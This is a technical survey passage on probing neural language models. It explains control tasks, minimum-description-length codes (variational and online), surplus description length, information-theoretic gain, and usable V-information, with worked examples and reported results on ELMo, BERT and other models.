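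Mehrafarin and Konstas built two control tasks around this shortcut. The origin control applies Hewitt and Liang's construction to positions instead of words, giving all activations at the same position in the reasoning the same random label. The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the activations at the same position. If 40% of the activations at position 10 succeed and 10% of those at position 200 do, the shuffle leaves these rates unchanged. A probe can still learn that the success rate is higher at position 10, but it can no longer learn which activations there are the successful ones.

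| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the probes can identify positions to some extent and memorize labels for them. The within-position control shows that position helps very little on the real task. All 50 probes, one for each model and task, did better on the real labels than on this control. The smallest margin was 0.042, for Qwen on a task about judging causes, where the probe scored only 0.524 on the real labels and so detected almost nothing.

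The within-position control shuffles labels among individual examples, but held-out scores do not necessarily fall to chance, because each position keeps its own success rate. The control also avoids the problem behind negative selectivity, because it measures only what a shortcut contributes to the real task. The same method would work for words. Shuffling the real tags among all occurrences of "bark", for example, would preserve its mixture of nouns and verbs. Doing this for every word would show how well a probe does when it can learn only each word's usual tags.

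A control of this kind covers only the shortcut its designers had in mind. Activations at the same position in two chains of reasoning usually belong to different tokens, and some tokens, such as digits in a calculation, may lead to the right answer more often than others. A probe that learned to recognize those tokens would still outperform both of Mehrafarin and Konstas's controls.

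## Measuring effort: description length

Selectivity depends heavily on a probe's size and training, and Hewitt and Liang had to pick the most selective settings by hand. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring both how well a probe predicts the labels and how much effort it needs to do so. They express both in bits and add them. The idea comes from a statistical principle that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Under this principle, as Grünwald and Roos (2019) put it in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, the best explanation of a dataset is the one that allows the shortest description of it.

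### Sending labels to someone who has the activations

Voita and Titov imagine two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the activation for every word in a dataset, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If she ignores the activations and treats all K possible labels alike, each label takes log₂ K bits, which is one bit with two possible labels and about 5.5 bits with 45 part-of-speech tags. Voita and Titov call this the uniform code.

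The activations help because Alice and Bob can both run a probe on them and reserve short codewords for the labels it gives high probability. Suppose the probe assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 to the four possible tags for a word. Alice and Bob can then use the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so Bob always knows where one ends. The codewords are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long, and each length equals −log₂ of the tag's probability.

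Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, trace this general relation between lengths and probabilities to Kraft's inequality, by which the codeword lengths ℓ of any such code satisfy Σ 2^(−ℓ) ≤ 1. A one-bit codeword takes up half of this total and a two-bit codeword a quarter, so Alice can shorten some codewords only by lengthening others. The shares 2^(−ℓ) therefore behave like probabilities. Conversely, any set of probabilities p defines a code with lengths of −log₂ p, apart from rounding, which adds at most one bit for the whole dataset if Alice encodes all the labels together.

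Let p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ) be the probability that a probe with weights θ gives to the correct label yᵢ when it reads the activation xᵢ. The labels then cost

−Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ) bits.

This sum is the cross-entropy loss, which researchers already minimize when they train a classifier. Unlike accuracy, it depends on how confident the probe is. For example, suppose 80% of the words in a group are verbs and 20% are nouns, and two probes cannot tell them apart and always favour "verb". A probe that gives "verb" a probability of 0.8 uses 0.72 bits per word on average. A probe that gives it 0.99 uses 1.34 bits, more than the uniform code, although both probes are right equally often. Claude Shannon proved that the average code length is shortest when the probabilities match the true frequencies, a theorem that *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues,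 2026) builds on.

### Paying for the probe: the variational code

The calculation so far assumes that Bob already has the trained probe. But Alice trained it on the labels, which Bob lacks. A large enough probe could memorize every label and give each a probability close to 1, so sending the labels would seem to take almost no bits. Because the probe's weights would then contain the labels, the total has to include the bits needed to send the weights.

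The most direct way to do this is a two-part code, in which Alice first sends the weights and then the labels. The two must agree in advance on a precision ε for each weight and on a prior α, a probability distribution that says which weights they expect. For a probe with m weights, the total is

−log₂(α(θ) εᵐ) − Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ).

This is very wasteful for neural probes. The main probe in Voita and Titov's experiments has about two million weights. At 32 bits each, they would take more than 60 million bits, while the uniform code for all the labels takes about 5 million. Each halving of ε adds a bit per weight.

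Most weights do not need that much precision, however, because the probe works about equally well over a range of values. The variational code takes advantage of this by replacing each exact weight with a distribution β over acceptable values:

L_var = KL(β‖α) + E_{θ∼β}[−Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)].

The second term is the number of bits needed to send the labels, averaged over the acceptable weights. KL(β‖α), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far β departs from the prior and gives the number of bits needed to describe the probe. Suppose the prior spreads a weight evenly between −8 and 8. If the probe needs the weight to lie between 2 and 3, the divergence is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If the weight must lie between 2 and 2.25, it is 6 bits, and if any value in the range will do, it is 0 bits. Formally, this count is justified because Alice can send Bob other information through her choice among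 the acceptable values, which offsets some of the bits used to specify the weight.

Training adjusts β to minimize the whole sum, so a weight stays informative only if it saves more bits on the labels than it takes to encode. Voita and Titov use a prior that favours sparse networks, and training removes the units the probe does not need. The size of the remaining probe is a second, more tangible measure of effort.

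### Learning in instalments: the online code

The online code, also called the prequential code, avoids sending weights altogether. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting weights and the exact training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels with the uniform code. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to encode the second block. They retrain on both blocks, she encodes the third, and so on. Bob always has the same probe as Alice because he has the same data and follows the same procedure. If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, and θᵢ are the weights after training on the first tᵢ examples, the cost is

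L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_{θᵢ}(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations).

Here is an invented example with 1,000 labels of two kinds:

| Block | Labels in the block | Labels available for training | Bits per label | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 0.4 | 80 |
| 4 | 600 | 400 | 0.2 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 360 |

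The uniform code would take 1,000 bits. A probe that needed more examples to reach 0.2 bits per label would have a longer code, even if it ended up equally accurate. The online code measures effort by the amount of data a probe needs, whereas the variational code measures it by the information in the weights. The two measures correspond to two remedies that earlier researchers applied by hand, training on less data and shrinking the probe.

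Voita and Titov also split the online code into a part for the labels and a part for the probe. If the final probe, trained on all 1,000 labels, needed 0.15 bits per label, the labels would account for 150 bits and the probe for the other 210. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) depicts the probe's part as the area between the learning curve and its final level. Yang and colleagues point out that this split was only a heuristic, since the bits Alice sends encode only labels, not weights. They proved that when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, that area is on average an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights.

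### What random labels cost

If a coin toss had decided each of the 1,000 labels, no probe could use the previous blocks to predict the next one better than chance. The expected code length would be at least one bit per label, or 1,000 bits in all. A probe that fit chance patterns in the earlier blocks would need more bits. For example, giving a probability of 0.9 to one side of a fair coin takes 1.74 bits per toss on average.

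The number of these bits attributed to the probe depends on which final loss researchers subtract. Suppose a large probe memorizes all 1,000 random labels but assigns equal probability to both labels on new examples. Voita and Titov subtract the final probe's loss on the memorized labels, which is zero, so they attribute all 1,000 bits to the probe. Donoway and colleagues subtract the loss on held-out data, which is still one bit per label, so they attribute none. Their version therefore leaves out what the probe memorized and measures only what training taught it about new examples.

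The random labels in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks can take fewer bits to encode than coin tosses, because every occurrence of a word has the same label. Suppose the 1,000 examples consisted of 200 different words, each with a random label. If a probe learned each word's label the first time it appeared, the code would need one bit for each of those 200 first appearances and none for the other 800 examples. The total of 200 bits is less than the 360 for the real labels in the example above. Memorizing words can therefore produce a short code, but whether it does in practice depends on how much data the probe needs to learn each word.

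### Codelengths on ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using the same default probe, which has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. They also included layer 0, ELMo's context-free word embeddings. Each table cell gives the real task first and the control task second, with codelengths in kilobits.

| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
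|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, which gives it a selectivity of −2.6 points. This happens because layer 0 identifies the word but lacks the context that real tags partly depend on. The higher control accuracy is therefore not a mistake, although Voita and Titov say that accuracy is wrong here and codelength is right. The random tags are still harder to learn, with a codelength of 267 kilobits against 163 for the real tags. To learn them, the probe must store a separate fact about each word, whereas words with the same real tag have similar embeddings that a general rule can exploit.

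The gap is much wider at layer 1, where the variational code is 470 kilobits for the control task and 85 for the real task. Voita and Titov write that the control codes are at least twice as long as the real ones. This is true at layers 1 and 2, but at layer 0 the ratio is only 1.6 for the variational code and 1.7 for the online code.

Most of the difference lies in the price of the probe, and the pruned probes show it directly. Each started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units. After training, these remained:

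| Layer | Real task: inputs–first hidden–second hidden | Control task: inputs–first hidden–second hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406–33–49 | 427–214–137 |
| 1 | 664–55–35 | 824–272–260 |
| 2 | 750–75–41 | 815–308–481 |

At layer 1 this leaves roughly 40,000 weights for the real task and 307,000 for the control task. Hewitt and Liang had also found that a narrow probe is enough for real tags, but they had to try different widths. Here training determines the width, although the result also depends on the prior, which favors small networks.

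Voita and Titov then varied the probe, using one or two hidden layers of 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real task in eight of these ten settings and lower in the other two, so selectivity changed sign with the width of the probe. The real task had the shorter code in all ten settings, and its length varied little, from 159 to 163 kilobits for the variational code and from 163 to 173 for the online code.

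The control task's code lengths were less stable. At layer 0 its online code ranged from 275 to 438 kilobits across probes, because narrow probes are poor at memorizing thousands of words. The stability that Voita and Titov emphasize therefore applies to the real task's code length and to which task has the shorter code, but the size of the gap still depends on the probe.

Codelength also varied little across five random seeds, which determine a probe's starting weights. With seed 1, accuracy was 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2. With seed 0, it was 97.38% on layer 1 and 97.48% on layer 2. A researcher comparing accuracies could have ranked either layer higher by chance, whereas the two layers' codelengths remained clearly different.

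### Trained and untrained networks

In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept its word embeddings but had random weights in the layers above. They used seven tasks. Three are less self-explanatory than the rest: constituents are phrases such as "something bigger or deeper", semantic roles describe who does what to whom, and coreference is the question of whether two expressions refer to the same thing. These are the variational codes in kilobits:

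| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1: trained / random | Layer 2: trained / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 483 | 209 / 273 | 252 / 273 |
| Constituents | 1,181 | 603 / 877 | 719 / 875 |
| Dependencies | 158 | 80 / 103 | 94 / 103 |
| Named entities | 40 | 27 / 34 | 30 / 34 |
| Semantic roles | 411 | 228 / 306 | 272 / 306 |
| Coreference | 57.4 | 50.3 / 54.5 | 56.8 / 54.3 |
| Relations between nouns | 11.5 | 8.0 / 9.7 | 8.4 / 9.7 |

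Random layers help because they mix information about neighbouring words into each activation. On part of speech, they shorten the code from 483 to 273 kilobits, and training ELMo shortens it by only another 64 kilobits at layer 1. Much of what a probe needs for this task is therefore available without training the layers above the embeddings.

Voita and Titov write that the codes are longer for the random network, as they expected. Their table has one exception, coreference at layer 2, where the variational code is 56.8 kilobits for the trained network and 54.3 for the random one. The online code is still shorter for the trained network, at 55 kilobits and 65 for the random one. The exception may come from the variational probe, which reached only 90.3% accuracy on the trained network, compared with 92.2% for an ordinary probe. On the random network, the two probes were about equally accurate.

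The two codes also disagree about which layer is better for some tasks. For named entities, the variational code is shorter at layer 1 than at layer 2 (27 against 30 kilobits), but the online code is slightly shorter at layer 2 (26 against 27). The same happens with relations between nouns. The codes agree well on large differences but not reliably on small ones.

### What codelength adds to selectivity

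Voita and Titov's main argument for codelength is that accuracy barely distinguishes real labels from random ones, or trained networks from random ones. The differences look small partly because of the scale. For part-of-speech tagging at layer 1, accuracy is 97.8% with the trained network and 95.7% with the random one. The random network's error rate is nearly double the trained network's (4.3% against 2.2%), while its variational code is only 31% longer. The results on seeds and probe sizes are better evidence for codelength, because its ranking stays the same across these settings while accuracy's changes.

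Codelength also accounts for memorization without a second task. A probe that memorizes many separate facts needs more information in its weights or more training examples, and either makes the code longer. A researcher can therefore compare two layers directly on the real labels. Judging whether a single code is short still requires a baseline, and Voita and Titov used control tasks and random networks.

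Codelength does not show what kind of information the probe used. Hewitt and Liang suspected that ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second because words are easier to identify there. The code for the real task is also shorter at the first layer, at 85 kilobits against 103. But the control code is shorter there too, at 470 kilobits against 612, so easier word identification could also explain this result. The gap between the control code and the real code, the closest equivalent of selectivity, is larger at the second layer. Codelength and this gap therefore rank the layers in opposite orders, as accuracy and selectivity did.

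### Choices that change the codelength

The description length does not include anything that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, including the probe's design and starting weights. If they agreed on a probe that had already learned English grammar, the description length could be short for any activations that let the probe identify the words and their order. Voita and Titov's ten settings all use MLPs that start from random weights, so they show stability within one family of probes.

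For the variational code, the user must also supply the prior. In the earlier example, a weight between 2 and 3 took 4 bits to encode under a prior from −8 to 8. Under a prior from 0 to 4, it would have taken 2. Voita and Titov used a single variational method throughout. They note that Blier and Ollivier, working on images in 2018, found variational codes far longer than online ones, and they suspect that the particular variational method was the reason. If so, the choice of method can change the code length a lot.

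The length of the online code depends on the block schedule. Suppose Alice sends the same 1,000 labels in two blocks of 100 and 900. The probe trained on the first 100 labels still needs 0.6 bits per label for the other 900, so the total is 100 + 540 = 640 bits instead of 360, with no change in the activations or the probe. Voita and Titov used eleven blocks. The first holds 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubles the amount sent so far. Finer blocks allow more frequent retraining and usually give a shorter code, but they require more computation. The code length also depends on the order of the examples, so Donoway and colleagues advise using the same order in every comparison or averaging over several.

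The amount of data can change which representation has the shortest code. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, describe the online code as the area under a curve that plots a probe's loss against the number of training examples. One representation can have the smaller area with few examples and another with many. They found that on the ELMo part-of-speech task, layer 0 had the shortest code with 461 examples, 12% shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 examples, layer 1 had the shortest code, and layer 0's was 76% longer.

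In one of their theoretical examples, each input is a string of 100 bits, and the label is whether the number of ones in certain fixed positions is odd. One representation gives the answer directly but is wrong 10% of the time. The other gives the raw string, from which a learner must work out the relevant positions. With the noisy answer, each label takes about 0.47 bits to encode, however many examples there are. With the raw strings, a learner that works out the positions needs about 100 examples at one bit each, and later labels need no more bits. The noisy answer therefore gives the shorter code below roughly 210 examples, and the raw strings give the shorter code above that. With enough data, codelength favours the representation that leaves the whole computation to the probe, because the bits used to learn the rule are counted only once.

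Whitney and colleagues propose to fix a target loss ε and count only the bits above it:

surplus description length = Σᵢ max(L(i) − ε, 0),

where L(i) is the expected loss after training on i examples. In the invented example, a target of 0.2 bits gives a surplus of 80 + 40 + 40 = 160 bits. Sending another 10,000 labels at 0.2 bits each would add 2,000 bits to the online code and nothing to the surplus. If the probe never reaches the target, the method reports only a lower bound. On ELMo with 461 examples it gave lower bounds for all three layers, so it did not declare a winner too early. With the larger dataset and a target of 0.1, the surplus was 2,765 for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2, while layer 0 still had not reached the target.

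This removes the dependence on dataset size once there is enough data to reach the target, but the researcher now has to choose the target. The surplus also still depends on the probe, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted to find the representation that lets engineers learn a task from the fewest labels. For that purpose it doesn't matter whether the network or the probe computes the answer, so their measure can't be used to settle that question either.

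The online code also has practical limits. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) applied it to many versions of CoVe, an older model that produces word vectors from context. Codelengths were indistinguishable across versions that differed widely in how well they did their own training task, and this range was even wider than with the usual score based on correct predictions. The same paper notes that the code needs labels from a fixed set of categories, which rules out probes that predict a distance in a sentence's grammatical tree. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) estimated the information in trained models with the online code and with another code that trains the model under the guidance of teacher models. The online estimate was typically several times larger, so its absolute size is a poor measure of how much information a model contains.

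### How recent studies use codelength

Most studies from 2025 and 2026 use the online code, which works with an ordinary probe, and report its length relative to the uniform code so that datasets of different sizes can be compared. For the invented example, Voita and Titov would report a compression of 1,000/360 = 2.8. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses the same ratio to compare how models of different languages encode features of speech sounds. Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, report the share of bits saved, which would be 64% in this example.

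Dividing by the uniform code makes the units comparable but does not remove the effect of dataset size. With 10,000 more labels at 0.2 bits each, the example's online code would grow to 2,360 bits and the uniform code to 11,000. The compression would rise from 2.8 to 4.7 and the saving from 64% to 79%, even though the activations and the probe are the same. This effect can distort comparisons between languages with different amounts of data.

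Pagani and colleagues studied Chronos-Bolt, a model that forecasts time series. They fed it pure waves of different frequencies and trained linear probes to tell whether a wave's frequency was above or below a threshold. The saving over the uniform code was close to 100% in the four main blocks of the decoder, which produces the forecasts, but lower at the output layer, especially for low frequencies. With random labels, the probes saved nothing or needed more bits than the uniform code, which Pagani and colleagues take to confirm that the probes are selective. But they drew a new random label for each example, so this result checks the procedure without bounding how much the probe could memorize. The same is true of Huq and colleagues' result with shuffled labels.

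They also tried 100 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the shortest code. Voita and Titov had presented codelength as a way to avoid such searches. The search does little harm here, though, because Alice would need only about seven bits to tell Bob which of the 100 agreed combinations to use. There is no equally simple correction for choosing the combination with the best selectivity.

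*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) applies the online code to explanations instead of activations. The explanations score each word of a prompt by its importance to the model's answer. A probe reads the highest scores and predicts whether the model took its answer from the prompt or from memory. The fewer bits per answer the probe needs, the more informative the explanation. Sun and colleagues added this measure because directly estimating the information shared between scores and answers does not penalize complexity and tends to overfit.

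In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) used the online code to measure how easily a probe can read a person's gender from a model's activations for a short biography. They drew on a dataset of 396,347 biographies and compared each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and other text-encoding models with the same layer of a randomly initialized copy. In the trained models, compression of gender tended to fall through the layers until, near the end, it was lower than in the random copies. It then rose to its highest value in the final layer.

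Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count a layer as biased only if it compresses gender clearly better than its random copy does. By this standard the layers just before the rise contain no bias, although a probe may still read gender from them. The random copy probably does well because it keeps words such as "he" and "she" distinguishable, much as random layers helped Voita and Titov's probes. A better score for the random copy therefore shows that training made gender harder to read in those layers, but not whether the trained model represents gender there. The comparison is more informative about attempts to remove bias. Some attempts made the models' outputs less biased but made gender easier to read from the models' activations, which testing only the outputs would have missed.

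## Information-theoretic arguments about what probing measures

Selectivity and codelength both penalize a probe that has to learn a lot on its own. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that this is a mistake. If probing is meant to measure how much information a representation holds about a property, they argued, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large. But they also proved that, on this definition, a representation holds exactly as much information about the property as the sentence it came from, which makes the purpose of probing unclear.

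### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a tag T that takes each value t with probability p(t), it is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t).

If a word is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, its tag has an entropy of one bit. If 90% of words are nouns and the rest are verbs, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because guessing "noun" is usually right.

Mutual information measures how much of this uncertainty an observation removes. Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common, and the representation R is a single number that is high for half of the words and low for the rest. Of the words with a high number, 90% are verbs, and of those with a low number, 90% are nouns. Anyone who sees the number is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty instead of one bit, so the mutual information is

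I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits,

where H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R and makes the best possible use of it.

### The case for the best available probe

Researchers do not know the true probabilities, so they have to estimate H(T|R), and a probe gives them a way to do it. On average, its loss on held-out words is

cross-entropy = H(T|R) + KL(p‖q),

where p stands for the true probabilities of the tags given the activation and q for the probe's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative. The probe's loss can therefore only overstate the remaining uncertainty, and H(T) minus the loss can only understate the mutual information, apart from sampling error. In the example, an overcautious probe that gives the likelier tag a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9 has a loss of 0.64 bits. A researcher would then estimate the mutual information at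 0.36 bits, when it is really 0.53. A better probe would bring the estimate closer to the truth, and no probe could push it too high.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that limiting a probe's capacity only worsens the estimate of how much information a representation holds. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy because a probe's only input is the activation, so whatever it predicts correctly about new words must be predictable from the activation. Learning the task just means learning to use information that is already there. Strictly, the best probe by this argument is the one with the lowest held-out loss, which is usually but not always the most accurate.

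"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" also objects to control tasks. A control task gives "love" the same label, noun or verb, in every sentence, so it does not resemble real language. A lookup table with no learned weights solves it as well as anything can. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

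Hewitt and Liang reported that MLP probes often mislabel "Systems" in company names. Pimentel and colleagues reply that complex probes are more accurate overall and so give a less misleading picture. This reply is weak for part-of-speech tagging, where the MLP was hardly more accurate than the linear probe, but their main argument does not depend on it.

### Why a representation holds no more than its input

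The difficulty comes from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. For any function f,

I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X).

Computation can discard information about T but cannot add any, because anyone who has X could carry out the same computation.

A network's activations R are a function of the sentence S, so I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S). If no two sentences produce the same activations, then S is also a function of R. The same reasoning then gives I(T;S) ≤ I(T;R), so the two quantities are equal.

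Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two sentences share activations, because there are countably many sentences and a continuum of possible activations. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved that this almost surely holds for decoder-only transformers. In these models, the activation at a token depends only on the text so far, so the activation for "bark" in "The dogs bark at night" holds as much information as "The dogs bark" and nothing about "at night". Coarse rounding can also break the assumption. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no identical last-token activations in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or after rounding activations to 8 bits, but a modest number after rounding to 4 bits.

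This result implies that every layer that preserves the sentence has the same mutual information with part of speech, and so does an untrained network that preserves it. A perfect probe would only measure how far a sentence determines the tags of its words, which is a fact about the language. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and write that under their definition the search for syntax in such representations is "nonsensical". *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a representation that replaces every sentence with its own unique integer. This representation would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation of the sentence.

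The result also changes how to read the comparisons between ELMo's two upper layers. Pimentel and colleagues treat the KL term as estimation error, but if both layers preserve the sentence, any real difference in a probe's loss between them comes from that term.

### Control functions and gain

To give their estimates a baseline, Pimentel and colleagues introduced control functions. A control function c strips information from the representation, and the gain is the information about the property that the stripping removes:

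gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R).

Their control functions keep only the word itself, so "bark" has the same vector in "The dogs bark at night" and "The bark of the oak is thick". The gain is what the context adds. To estimate it, they train one probe on the contextual activations and another on fixed word vectors, then subtract the first probe's loss from the second's. With perfect probes, the gain would equal the information that the rest of the sentence provides about the tag, so it would again describe the language and not the network.

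They tested multilingual BERT on eleven languages and two tasks. One was part of speech, and the other was to name the relation between a word and the word it depends on, such as subject or object. They used two kinds of fixed word vectors. fastText vectors come from prior training on text, so words used in similar ways tend to have similar vectors. One-hot vectors give each word an arbitrary code, and the probe has to learn about every word from the labelled data. For each estimate they trained 50 MLP probes with different settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. These are the gains in bits:

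| Language | Part of speech: over fastText | Part of speech: over one-hot | Dependency label: over fastText | Dependency label: over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Czech | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| English | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Finnish | −0.06 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Indonesian | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Korean | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.10 |
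| Marathi | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Tamil | −0.11 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.27 |
| Telugu | −0.00 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Turkish | −0.13 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Urdu | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

BERT improved on fastText in only five of the eleven languages on part of speech. Pimentel and colleagues take this to show that most words are not very ambiguous, which makes part of speech a poor test of contextual representations. On dependency labels, BERT improved on fastText in every language. Pimentel and colleagues describe the largest gain, 0.55 bits in English, as at most 12% more information than the baseline, but the 12% is a share of the labels' total entropy of 4.48 bits. The gain can also reasonably be measured against the uncertainty left by the fastText probe. BERT reduced that uncertainty from 1.00 bits to 0.45, or by more than half.

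By the data-processing inequality, a true gain cannot be negative. The negative estimates arise because each loss contains its own error:

estimated gain = true gain + KL(control probe) − KL(BERT probe).

A probe's loss can only overestimate the lowest loss achievable from a representation, but the difference between two probes' losses can be too high or too low. In Basque, for example, the BERT probe's loss must have exceeded its minimum by more than the fastText probe's did.

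The two controls also give different results. Both kinds of vector identify the word, so they should hold the same information about its tag and lead to the same gain. But in Basque the part-of-speech gains are −0.06 and 0.44 bits. This half-bit difference reflects how easily a probe learns from the two kinds of vector, and it is larger than any part-of-speech gain over fastText.

Estimated gains can also be positive when the true gain is zero. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, trained probes to predict whether an image classifier's answer was correct. One probe received the classifier's confidence as input, and another also received signals about how the network had routed its processing. Liang and colleagues generated the correctness labels from the confidence alone, so the extra signals could not add information. An MLP probe still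 showed a gain in 308 of 600 evaluations.

The false gains arose because the software kept the version of each probe with the best validation accuracy, while the researchers scored the probes by their loss. When they chose versions by loss instead, the false gains disappeared, but they then missed a planted signal of about 0.007 bits in all 40 trials. Pimentel and colleagues chose their probes by loss, so this fault does not affect their table. Still, a gain as small as the 0.02 bits for Czech could easily come from one probe being better trained than the other.

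### Are selectivity and gain equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction and also argue that selectivity and gain amount to the same thing. They begin by rewriting a probe's loss:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q).

A probe's loss can be low because the mutual information is high or because the KL term is low. Zhu and Rudzicz interpret the second case as the probe having learned the task. This separates two reasons why one probe might beat another. But the KL term cannot be negative, so a probe still cannot do well unless the information is in the representation, and Pimentel and colleagues' bound still holds.

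For the equivalence result, Zhu and Rudzicz measure selectivity in cross-entropy, as the loss on the control task minus the loss on the real task. Write KL_real for the error of the probe on the real task, KL_task for that of the probe on random labels, and KL_func for that of the probe on the stripped representation. Then, up to a constant,

- selectivity = I(T;R) − (KL_real − KL_task)
- estimated gain = true gain − (KL_real − KL_func)

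In both cases, the error is one probe's KL term minus another's, but the two errors may differ in size because memorizing random labels is a different problem from predicting real labels from word vectors. To show that the errors differ only by irrelevant terms, Zhu and Rudzicz assume perfect randomization, meaning that the random labels are independent of the representation and the stripped representation is independent of the real labels. Neither original method meets this condition, because Hewitt and Liang's random tags depend on the word, which can be identified from the activation, and Pimentel and colleagues' control functions keep the word on purpose.

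Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the two criteria in practice. They trained part-of-speech probes on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked the combinations by each criterion. A Spearman correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Language | Selectivity in accuracy vs gain in cross-entropy | Selectivity in accuracy vs selectivity in cross-entropy | Gain in accuracy vs gain in cross-entropy |
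|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

They conclude that the criteria "highly agree", because the correlations in the first column are about as high as those in the other two, which they regard as strong baselines. But a correlation of 0.16 is very low, since it means that one ranking accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the other. The baselines show only that each criterion's ranking in accuracy barely agrees with its ranking in cross-entropy. The switch between measures could be hiding a real agreement between selectivity and gain, but these correlations cannot confirm it. The derivation is about selectivity and gain when both are measured in cross-entropy, and none of the three columns compares that pair.

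The two criteria might show a weak positive correlation even if they weren't equivalent, because both use the same probe's performance on the real task. Similar settings, such as a small weight decay and one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units, did well on both criteria, which is slightly better evidence of equivalence. The main argument for equivalence is therefore the derivation, which covers idealized versions of the two methods.

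### Information that a limited probe can use

One way around the data-processing argument is to define information differently. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts from the example of encrypted messages. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with an opponent's plans as the original text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone who cannot break the code.

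Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a predictive family V, the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. V could be the set of all linear probes, for example. The usable information, or V-information, is

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R),

where H_V(T|R) is the lowest expected loss of any rule in V that reads R, and H_V(T) is the lowest expected loss without R. If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. For smaller families the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information.

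Suppose two numbers in an activation are each high or low at random, and a word is a verb when exactly one of them is high and a noun otherwise. The mutual information between the activation and the part of speech is one bit. A linear probe can classify three of the four combinations correctly, but its expected loss is at least one bit, the loss from giving both answers equal probability. The usable information for linear probes is therefore zero. If the next layer computes a single number that is high for verbs and low for nouns, the usable information rises to one bit while the mutual information stays the same. This fits the improvement that Alain and Bengio saw across the layers of ResNet-50.

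*From Entropy to Epiplexity* applies similar reasoning to AlphaZero, which learned to play games at a superhuman level from the rules and its own play. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so classical information theory seems to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. A theory that accounts for limits on computation can avoid that conclusion.
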